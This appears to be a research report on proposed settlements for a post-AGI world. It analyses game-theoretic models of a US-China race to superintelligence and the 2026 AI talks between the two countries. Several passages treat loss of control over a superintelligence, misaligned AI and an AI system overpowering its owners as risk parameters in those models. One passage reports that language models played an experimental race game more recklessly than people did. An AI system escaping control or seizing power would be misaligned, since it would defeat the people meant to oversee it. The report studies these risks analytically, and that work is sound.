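# Long-term settlements for a post-AGI world: game theory, ethics and the risk of a violent race

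## What is the race for, and what would a settlement settle?

A settlement for a post-AGI world is a lasting agreement among rivals on how to divide power and resources once advanced AI exists. People who propose one worry mostly about the years before then. If governments and companies expect that whoever builds very capable AI first will gain lasting power over the rest, each has a reason to hurry and to skimp on safety work, and a state that expects to lose has a reason to attack. An agreement that left the losers with something worth having would make losing the race less frightening.

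AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in every field. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI, and the White House said in September 2026 that China had agreed to do the same (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). This report uses the word in its narrower sense. A race is a contest in which each side gains by arriving before its rivals and so is tempted to take less care.

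### Could a small lead become permanent?

The race is dangerous because the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and to keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). A country with such an advantage could bring about lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse.

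The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a more capable successor. Whether this turns a small lead into a large one depends on how capability grows. If it grows at a steady percentage rate, and a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly but six months late, the leader always stays ahead by the same factor. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI found that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that pace, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.8.

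Better AI could also raise the growth rate itself. In a simple model of this, capability *A* grows at the rate *gA*^(1+*b*), where *g* is a constant and *b* measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. At *b* = 0, capability grows at a steady percentage rate, as above. At *b* = 1, it would become infinite at some date *T*, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a factor of 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*), where *L* is the lag and *t* is the present date. With a six-month lag, the factor is 1.5 a year before *T* and 7 a month before it. Shortages of chips, electricity or good ideas would slow growth before capability became infinite, but even a short period of such growth could turn a lead of months into a very large gap in capability. If *b* is below zero, because each discovery makes the next one harder, the factor shrinks toward 1 and the follower nearly catches up.

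Much of the dispute is therefore about *b*. Optimists about fast growth point out that software is easy to copy, so a company with one AI that is good at research soon has many. Sceptics answer that research also needs experiments, which take chips and time. The lag is also disputed, because spies, departing employees and published papers carry a leader's methods to its rivals. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that growth comes from many innovations spread over a whole economy, so one team is unlikely to outrun everyone else combined.

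A state with a large technical lead would still have to turn it into power over others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A state far behind in AI but with nuclear missiles on submarines could inflict terrible damage on the leader, unless AI gave the leader a way to disable or intercept them. People who think a decisive advantage is possible usually have a capability like this in mind. They also note that the American monopoly consisted of a few bombs, whereas superintelligence would bring simultaneous advances in industry, intelligence-gathering and many kinds of weapons.

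Present figures show a US lead in inputs. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's count, which gives the United States roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he was defending American chip restrictions at the time. We cannot determine from this evidence the value of *b*, or whether any lead in software could disarm a nuclear power. A race can start without answers to these questions if leaders on one side think a decisive advantage is fairly likely, or think that their rivals do.

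### Two games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome, counting everything it cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can be bad for all of them.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects who can each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other. Here the parties are two states, A and B, and each can race or hold back. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

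| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Trust does not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

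The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all keep their posts, though any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game a state prefers to hold back if its rival does (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to race if its rival races (2 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and what a state does depends on how much it trusts the other. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds, so two states that both want restraint can still race because they doubt each other.

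In a stag hunt, inspections and frank talks may be enough to secure joint restraint, because they raise *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change, and dividing the gains is one way to change them. If a state that races alone in the first table must hand 2.5 of its 5 to the other, racing alone yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. Holding back against a racing rival also yields 2.5, which is more than the 1 from racing too, so each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

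This arithmetic holds only if the winner has to share. A state that had won a decisive advantage could keep all 5, and its rival knows that beforehand. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal but one would gain by breaking it later and cannot credibly promise not to.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

The same problem can lead to war. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall a strike the attacker believes is imminent. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when Israel bombed its unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, so the attack was preventive. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, although historians disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack.

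Bombing or sabotaging a data centre because its owner might have superintelligence in two years would be preventive, meaning that it would aim to stop a shift in power rather than an imminent attack. The fear behind a preventive attack is harder to calm than the fear of an imminent one. A rival can persuade a government by telephone that no missiles are on their way, but it cannot show what it will do with power it does not yet have. The bargaining model of war, a theory from political science, treats this inability as one of the main reasons why states fight even when a deal would leave both better off. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept a preventive war.

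### What there is to divide, and among whom

Income is the easiest thing to share, because money can be divided into any amount and sent across borders. Military power is harder to share because its value is relative. Doubling everyone's forces leaves nobody better off, so a settlement could only fix a ratio or a ceiling. Control of AI means the right to instruct the most capable systems, alter them and switch them off. Rivals might hold it jointly, with vetoes, or each might keep its own systems. Control also affects every other share, because if one party alone commands a superintelligence, the income due to the others depends on that party's continued goodwill.

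Resources in space matter because of their scale. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and one percent of its output would be more than a hundred billion times what humanity now uses. If advanced AI made even a small part of this usable, a modest share could exceed everything any country owns today. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but lawyers dispute what it means for extracted materials.

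States are the obvious parties to a settlement because they have armies and sign treaties, but they do not own most of the technology. Private companies build the leading American systems, and they and the federal government have not settled who controls those systems. The government's access depends partly on the companies' consent. Tanner and colleagues write that an executive order of June 2026 allows developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Three days later, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

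Two governments could split the gains evenly and still leave most of their citizens with nothing. Countries outside the United States and China have only about a tenth of the computing power in the UN panel's count, so they would have little to withhold in any negotiation.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China, the two governments with the most at stake, have talked about AI several times this year, but they discussed its risks rather than how to divide what they are competing for. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI and signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

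In September, Chinese and US officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. At the close of Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue, with "the next round to be held in November", in the words of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, although the summit brought no major breakthrough, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted.

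Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Chinese negotiators hoped to fill some of these gaps in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed likely topics, including a common scale for grading risks and rules on what to report, how fast, and what should follow if a side failed to report. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already set a limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A settlement with a body to enforce it would go well beyond that limit.

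It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place, and no result from it is on record. Bessent had said beforehand that a dialogue in Shenzhen would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Bessent's account of that meeting nor the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports a session of the dialogue or a working channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two sides should discuss next, still described the dialogue as set for November.

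According to Bessent, the presidents' own meeting produced one point of substance, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report shows that he left its scope unclear, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. In the Chinese account, Xi asked more generally that AI remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

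An incident channel may keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and a rule about human involvement may slow a decision to use force. But the winner of the race would still take whatever gains there are, because neither measure divides them.

The same is true of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Tanner and colleagues write that Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Such cooperation could help poorer members use AI, but it gives them no claim on the income or power of whoever builds superintelligence first.

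## When does each side do better by racing than by holding back?

Whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on their payoffs, and writers on AI disagree about those payoffs. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the competition between the United States and China as a stag hunt. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that one technology can produce both games. Suppose that building nuclear weapons costs 1, and that if only one state builds them, it can take 2 from its rival. That state gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, so each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Using the weapons is more like a stag hunt, because a state that expects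 retaliation would rather not strike a rival that is holding its fire.

Researchers use formal models of the AI race to try to work out how large the gain from winning must be, compared with the danger of hurrying, for racing to be the better choice.

### When the prize outweighs the danger

The simplest model is in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two identical states each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. One state wins by developing AGI first and receives *A*. The other receives *B*, normally a smaller amount, from using the technology once it exists. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower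 state wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either state reduces both states' payoffs by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

| One state's expected payoff | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

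Against a rival at baseline, a state that accelerates raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. Its gain from speed, *G*, is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it pays *c* for it. Accelerating is better if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival accelerates, a state that also accelerates gets the same gain from speed without adding to *c*, which the rival's choice has already imposed on both. Accelerating is therefore better whenever *A* is larger than *B*. So the states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *G* is above *c* and in a stag hunt when it is below *c*.

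If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, then *G* = 1.6. When *c* is 1, a state gets 6 from joint restraint and 6.6 from accelerating alone, so both accelerate and get 5. When *c* is 3, accelerating alone yields 4.6, so a state that trusts its rival will hold back.

It also follows from the table that a state does better by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above *G*/*c*. This threshold is 53 percent when *c* is 3 and 94 percent when *c* is 1.7. A danger only slightly larger than the gain from speed therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't make it likely.

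If the winner must give the loser an amount *t*, the gap between winning and losing shrinks by 2*t*, which weakens the incentive to race. In the example with *c* at 1, any transfer above 1.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and with a transfer of 3, each side needs only 40 percent trust in the other to hold back.

The answer depends partly on the model's assumptions. Abraham and colleagues fix *c* at the same level whether one state accelerates or both do, so a state gains no safety by being the only careful one. If a second racer added to the danger, a state would have more reason to hold back alone. They also note that a follower might do better than a leader by copying the leader's work. If *B* were larger than *A*, neither state would want to accelerate, whatever the other did.

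They also assume that both governments see the same risks. Suppose instead that one government puts *c* at 3 and the other at 1. The government that sees less danger will race whatever the other does. If the more worried government knows this, it will race too, because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

### Racing against a rival that pauses

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a model in which contestants can differ in strength to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model a state either pauses, which removes all danger from its own programme, or races. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure they base loosely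 on surveys of AI researchers.

The leader is ahead in capability by Δ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

The stronger side's chance of winning follows a logistic curve, which starts at 50 percent when there is no lead and approaches 100 percent as the lead grows. The number σ sets how gradually the curve rises, so a large σ means that the stronger side often loses. Because skipping safety work makes development faster, a state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability and gives up the same amount of safety. With σ at 0.1, that gain multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5, which raises an even chance to 82 percent.

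A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, each state gets −*C*. The payoffs below are for two equally strong states with *W* = 1, so that the winner takes everything and a safe loss is worth 0, and *C* = 2, so that loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| One state's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
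|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.125 |

A state that races against a pauser wins 82 percent of the time, and each win is worth an average of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.55. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.45, a little less than the 0.50 from pausing together. A state that pauses while its rival races wins only 18 percent of the time and shares in any disaster the rival causes, so its expected payoff is −0.06. This is again a stag hunt, but a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will.

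For equal states with these settings, both race when *C* is below 1.59, a region Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.59 and 8.86, in the region called Trust, each state pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.86, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses even if its rival races. Abraham and colleagues' model has no such region, because in that model a racing rival imposes the full harm on both sides no matter who wins. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pausing state that beats a racing rival prevents the disaster. If the disaster is bad enough, an 18 percent chance of preventing it is worth more than a better chance of winning.

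A government that regards loss of control as the end of its country might put *C* far above 8.86. Another might regard living under its rival as nearly as bad as extinction, so a payoff of 0 for a safe loss would be much too high.

Unequal strength changes the result in a way that matters for the United States and China. With *W*, σ and *C* as above, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance if both choose alike | *C* at which the laggard will join a pause | *C* at which the leader pauses even against a racer | Result at *C* = 2 |
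|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | 8.86 | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.79 | 4.31 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.56 | 1.35 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

The laggard keeps the two sides from both holding back. It expects to come second in a careful contest, so it has little to lose from a reckless attempt. When the lead is 0.1, the laggard would move in front by racing while the leader paused, so the leader races too. When the lead is 0.2, the leader can pause and still expect to win, so only the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this second case Subversion.

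They also describe racing as most tempting when the states are nearly level, while an article in Lawfare argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. Both views make sense given the table. Neither of two equal states will pause alone unless it fears disaster very much, but equal states need less fear to accept a joint pause than a leader and a laggard do. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, reaches a similar view of the laggard on political grounds, arguing that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

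*W* is the number that a settlement could change. If the loser of a safe race received 0.3 instead of nothing, *W* would fall to 0.7. For equal states, the threshold for a joint pause would drop from 1.59 to 0.81, and at *C* = 2 the trust each side needs would drop from 79 percent to 42 percent. This somewhat overstates the benefit of sharing, because the winner in the model still keeps its full 1. If the loser's share were taken from the winner's payoff, a safe win would also become less attractive.

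Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states to 0.76 and 2.16, because extra speed helps less when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Their formulas do not quite support that reading, because the two sides' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so one side always wins. The researchers also assume that a pause removes the whole 15 percent risk. If a moratorium ended before anyone had learned to control superintelligence, joint restraint would be worth less than 0.50.

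They argue that governments are starting to assign *C* a higher value, and they cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that researchers and the public are worried, but weaker evidence that governments are. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* described new alarm among the heads of competing AI companies, but also incentives that could make a slowdown unlikely.

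### Does the race defeat itself?

Americans who favour racing often argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States must not let a rival have it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that premise for the sake of argument. They also accept that governments understand the stakes, act rationally and put their own survival first, since governments would otherwise have no reason to race. They argue that anyone who believes all this should not want a race.

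If superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed rival would see a project to build it as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The rival might hold off if it did not understand the technology, but then it would not be racing. It might also hold off if it did not know how far the project had got, but a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. Or it might hold off because it thought it could still win, which implies a contest so close that neither side has time to be careful.

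A state that escaped war would still risk losing control of its AI system. A system strong enough to defeat every army would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement, because rivals could copy or interrupt slower progress. Such fast improvement would also leave engineers the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.

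Even if humans could control a superintelligence, the few people in command of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. So an American victory could end democracy in the United States, even though its advocates present it as a defence of democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. Their text implies that a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0, but their printed table swaps these two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They infer that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

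This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10, and another example in the same paper favors racing. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy. If those added ten percentage points to the risk of going ahead, the two choices would be equally bad. The case against racing therefore depends on a fairly high estimate of these dangers.

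The argument also changes if any of its assumptions fails. If winning gives no decisive advantage, a rival has less reason to attack, and neither an escaped system nor its owners could overpower everyone else. But winning is also worth less. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, *A* − *B* and *c* both shrink, and either might shrink faster. States could then sensibly compete for ordinary commercial and military gains, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country seeking a general technological lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had warned against a Chinese lead. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination and, if AI did become powerful enough for that, why assume that the United States would still control it.

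If the rival does not understand what superintelligence could do, the leader could finish building it without provoking an attack, although the dangers of losing control and of concentrated power would remain. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state without a competitor has no need to hurry, which is a good argument against racing for a government that acts only out of fear.

A government that wants to dominate could do better by racing even if its rival held back. If its leaders prized supremacy so much that racing alone was worth 11 to them instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, even with joint restraint still worth 10. Leaders who expected to command the superintelligence themselves might also count concentrated power as a benefit. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies will achieve "robust military superiority", which a rival could easily read as ambition,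 whatever its purpose.

A government may also race because it trusts its own engineers too much and underestimates the danger, even if it would have stopped given an accurate estimate. *The Manhattan Trap* makes its strongest case against people who want to race only because they fear a rival's victory and who agree that superintelligence would be hard to control. Its argument is much weaker against ambitious or overconfident governments.

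### Playing more than once

All the calculations so far concern a single choice, but states choose their pace year after year and can punish each other for past behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma of the first section, a side got 3 from joint restraint (*R*), 1 from mutual racing (*P*) and 5 from racing alone (*T*). Suppose the states play this game repeatedly and each follows a grim trigger strategy, holding back until the other races and then racing for ever.

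Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. It combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round at all. Lasting restraint is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A state that breaks the arrangement gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

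δ has to be at least 0.5 when *T* is 5, and at least 0.993 when racing alone would win a prize of 300. In the second case, even a state that cared about the future as much as the present would hold back only if the chance of the game ending was below about one in 150 per round. If a round lasts a year, anyone who expects superintelligence within a couple of decades thinks that chance is much higher.

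The formula also assumes that the rival can still punish the cheat. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent the punishment. If it received at least 3 in every later round, no amount of patience would make restraint the better choice.

A known end date undermines cooperation even when the prize is small. Levinson (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness*, uses the same payoffs and imagines ten rounds. Both sides defect in the tenth because no rounds follow it. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows which round will be the last, cooperation can survive. Growing certainty about when superintelligence will arrive could therefore make restraint harder to sustain.

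Abraham and colleagues build the end of the game into a repeated version of their own model. In each round AGI arrives with some fixed probability, written here as *r*, and the game ends when it does. Until then, each state earns interim returns from its ordinary progress in AI. If those returns are the same at either pace, a grim trigger sustains restraint when

*c* > *rG*.

A state that cheats gains from its speed only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival reacts. But cheating sets off a race that lasts until AGI arrives, so the state eventually bears the full cost *c*. When *G* is 1.6 and *c* is 1, the values that produced a prisoner's dilemma in the single game, restraint now holds if *r* is below 62.5 percent. If the prize is so large that *G* is 100, *r* has to be below 1 percent.

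A round here is the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. Inspections shorten the round by exposing cheating sooner, which lowers the chance that AGI arrives within it. This makes restraint easier to sustain, even between states that do not trust each other. Inspections help much less if the last steps to AGI are quick, because a state could then cheat and win between two inspections.

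Interim returns can undo this result. If a racing state earns *d* more per round than a restrained one, the condition becomes *c* > *rG* + *d*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 10 percent, the states expect nine rounds before AGI arrives. With *G* at 1.6 and *c* at 1, an extra return of 0.1 per round is then enough to break the arrangement. Abraham and colleagues stress the hopeful case, in which a careful pace yields better interim returns and a long wait therefore favours cooperation. The opposite seems at least as likely, since some AI companies earn more by releasing stronger models sooner.

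Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts from a single game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. This conflicts with the usual textbook lesson that repetition helps cooperation, which depends on payoffs that start afresh in every round. If this year's lead adds to next year's power, a state that holds back now may be too weak to punish its rival later.

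Root finds conditions under which the two sides would cooperate only after adding risks that build up as the race continues, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) and proliferation. Each further round then raises the risk of a disaster that would harm both sides, including the winner.

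## How much speed and danger does competition add?

In the last section's games, each side could only race or hold back, but real developers decide how much computing power to put into research, how much testing to skip and how long to wait before a release. Models of these choices can estimate how much speed rivalry adds and how much danger comes with it.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

Most of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. In the model as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team's own safe win is worth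 1 to it, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity therefore ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, to 1, where it considers that win no better than disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. When the top two teams are nearly level, the winner therefore takes almost no care.

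If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, μ/(*ne*), capped at 1. With μ and *e* both set to 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| Teams | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities known to all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous. A team benefits from its own safety precautions mainly when it wins, which happens less often when there are more teams, and the leader's margin over the runner-up also shrinks. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are. Teams that know they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety will decide the race, whereas a team that knows nothing gains only a little from such a cut because it probably won't change the result.

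Enmity matters even more. Lowering enmity (*e*) to 0.5 reduces the danger with two teams from 67 to 42 percent when capabilities are known, and from 50 percent to zero when they are not. Doubling μ, which makes skill count for more relative to haste, has the same effect.

The result about information is consistent with the last section's case for inspections. Those inspectors checked whether a state was keeping to an agreed pace. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model have no such agreement, and they use what they learn about each other only to compete.

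Han and colleagues later studied races with many rounds, in which players choose between safe and unsafe development each time and successful strategies spread. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a player who ignores safety may also be found out and earn nothing. Researchers have since run such races as experiments. The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is that players develop less safely when they fall behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models followed more extreme policies than people did. In the game those language models played, an accident wipes out only the careless company's earnings, whereas the economic models of 2026 mostly assume that a disaster would ruin everybody.

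### Three labs in an 18-month race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs during a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. At full speed, 50 percent goes to research on more capable models and 5 percent to safety research. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. These figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as an illustration rather than an estimate.

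Running a capable system adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step. A year of safety research cuts both risks at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what they would have been. Delay gives the labs more time to learn but also exposes them to danger for longer. In Gan's calibration, the benefit of learning usually outweighs the added exposure. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger and no lab would have a reason to slow down.

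A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. The labs also compete for a commercial prize that makes up half the industry's value. Arriving one year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

Cumulative hazard, *H*, adds up the risk over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the reduction in *H* from arriving one month later. *V* is 8.3 percent when labs put half their compute into research. *V* falls as labs slow down, because the longer they have already waited, the less danger is left to remove.

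Under a common rule the labs arrive together, so delay does not change anyone's odds of winning the prize. It costs them only the discount for waiting, which is 0.25 percent a month, and they do best by slowing until *V* has fallen to that level. A lab in a race counts only its own third of the reduction in danger. For that lab, a month of delay costs the same 0.25 percent plus 2.5 percent of its expected payoff in lost odds. It gains by slowing only if

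*V*/3 > 0.25 + 2.5,

which requires a *V* above 8.25 percent. The table shows what happens when one or both of the forces behind this figure are gone.

| Case | Labs slow until *V* falls to | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
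| Speed does not affect the prize, but each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, at least at first. Gan assumes that the labs' compute doubles every six months whatever they do, so progress continues. After 69 months they would have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, and 0.06 percent of that would be more than their entire starting amount. If investors stopped paying for new data centres once progress slowed, the period would last much longer. Gan also calculates that the best rule delaying arrival by no more than a year would allow 7.7 percent for research and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, so most of the benefit of the common rule depends on a delay of several years.

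### Why the prize matters more than the shared danger

If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the contest continues but each lab takes into account all the danger it adds, the risk falls only to 33 percent, which leaves 39 percent of the gap. The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent of the gap in the first calculation and 39 percent in the second, an average of 65 percent.

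How much each force adds depends on the order in which they are added, because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs a reduction in danger three times as large before it will slow down. This triples the influence of both the prize and the losses from waiting on its decision. Neither force alone would produce anything like the 18-month race.

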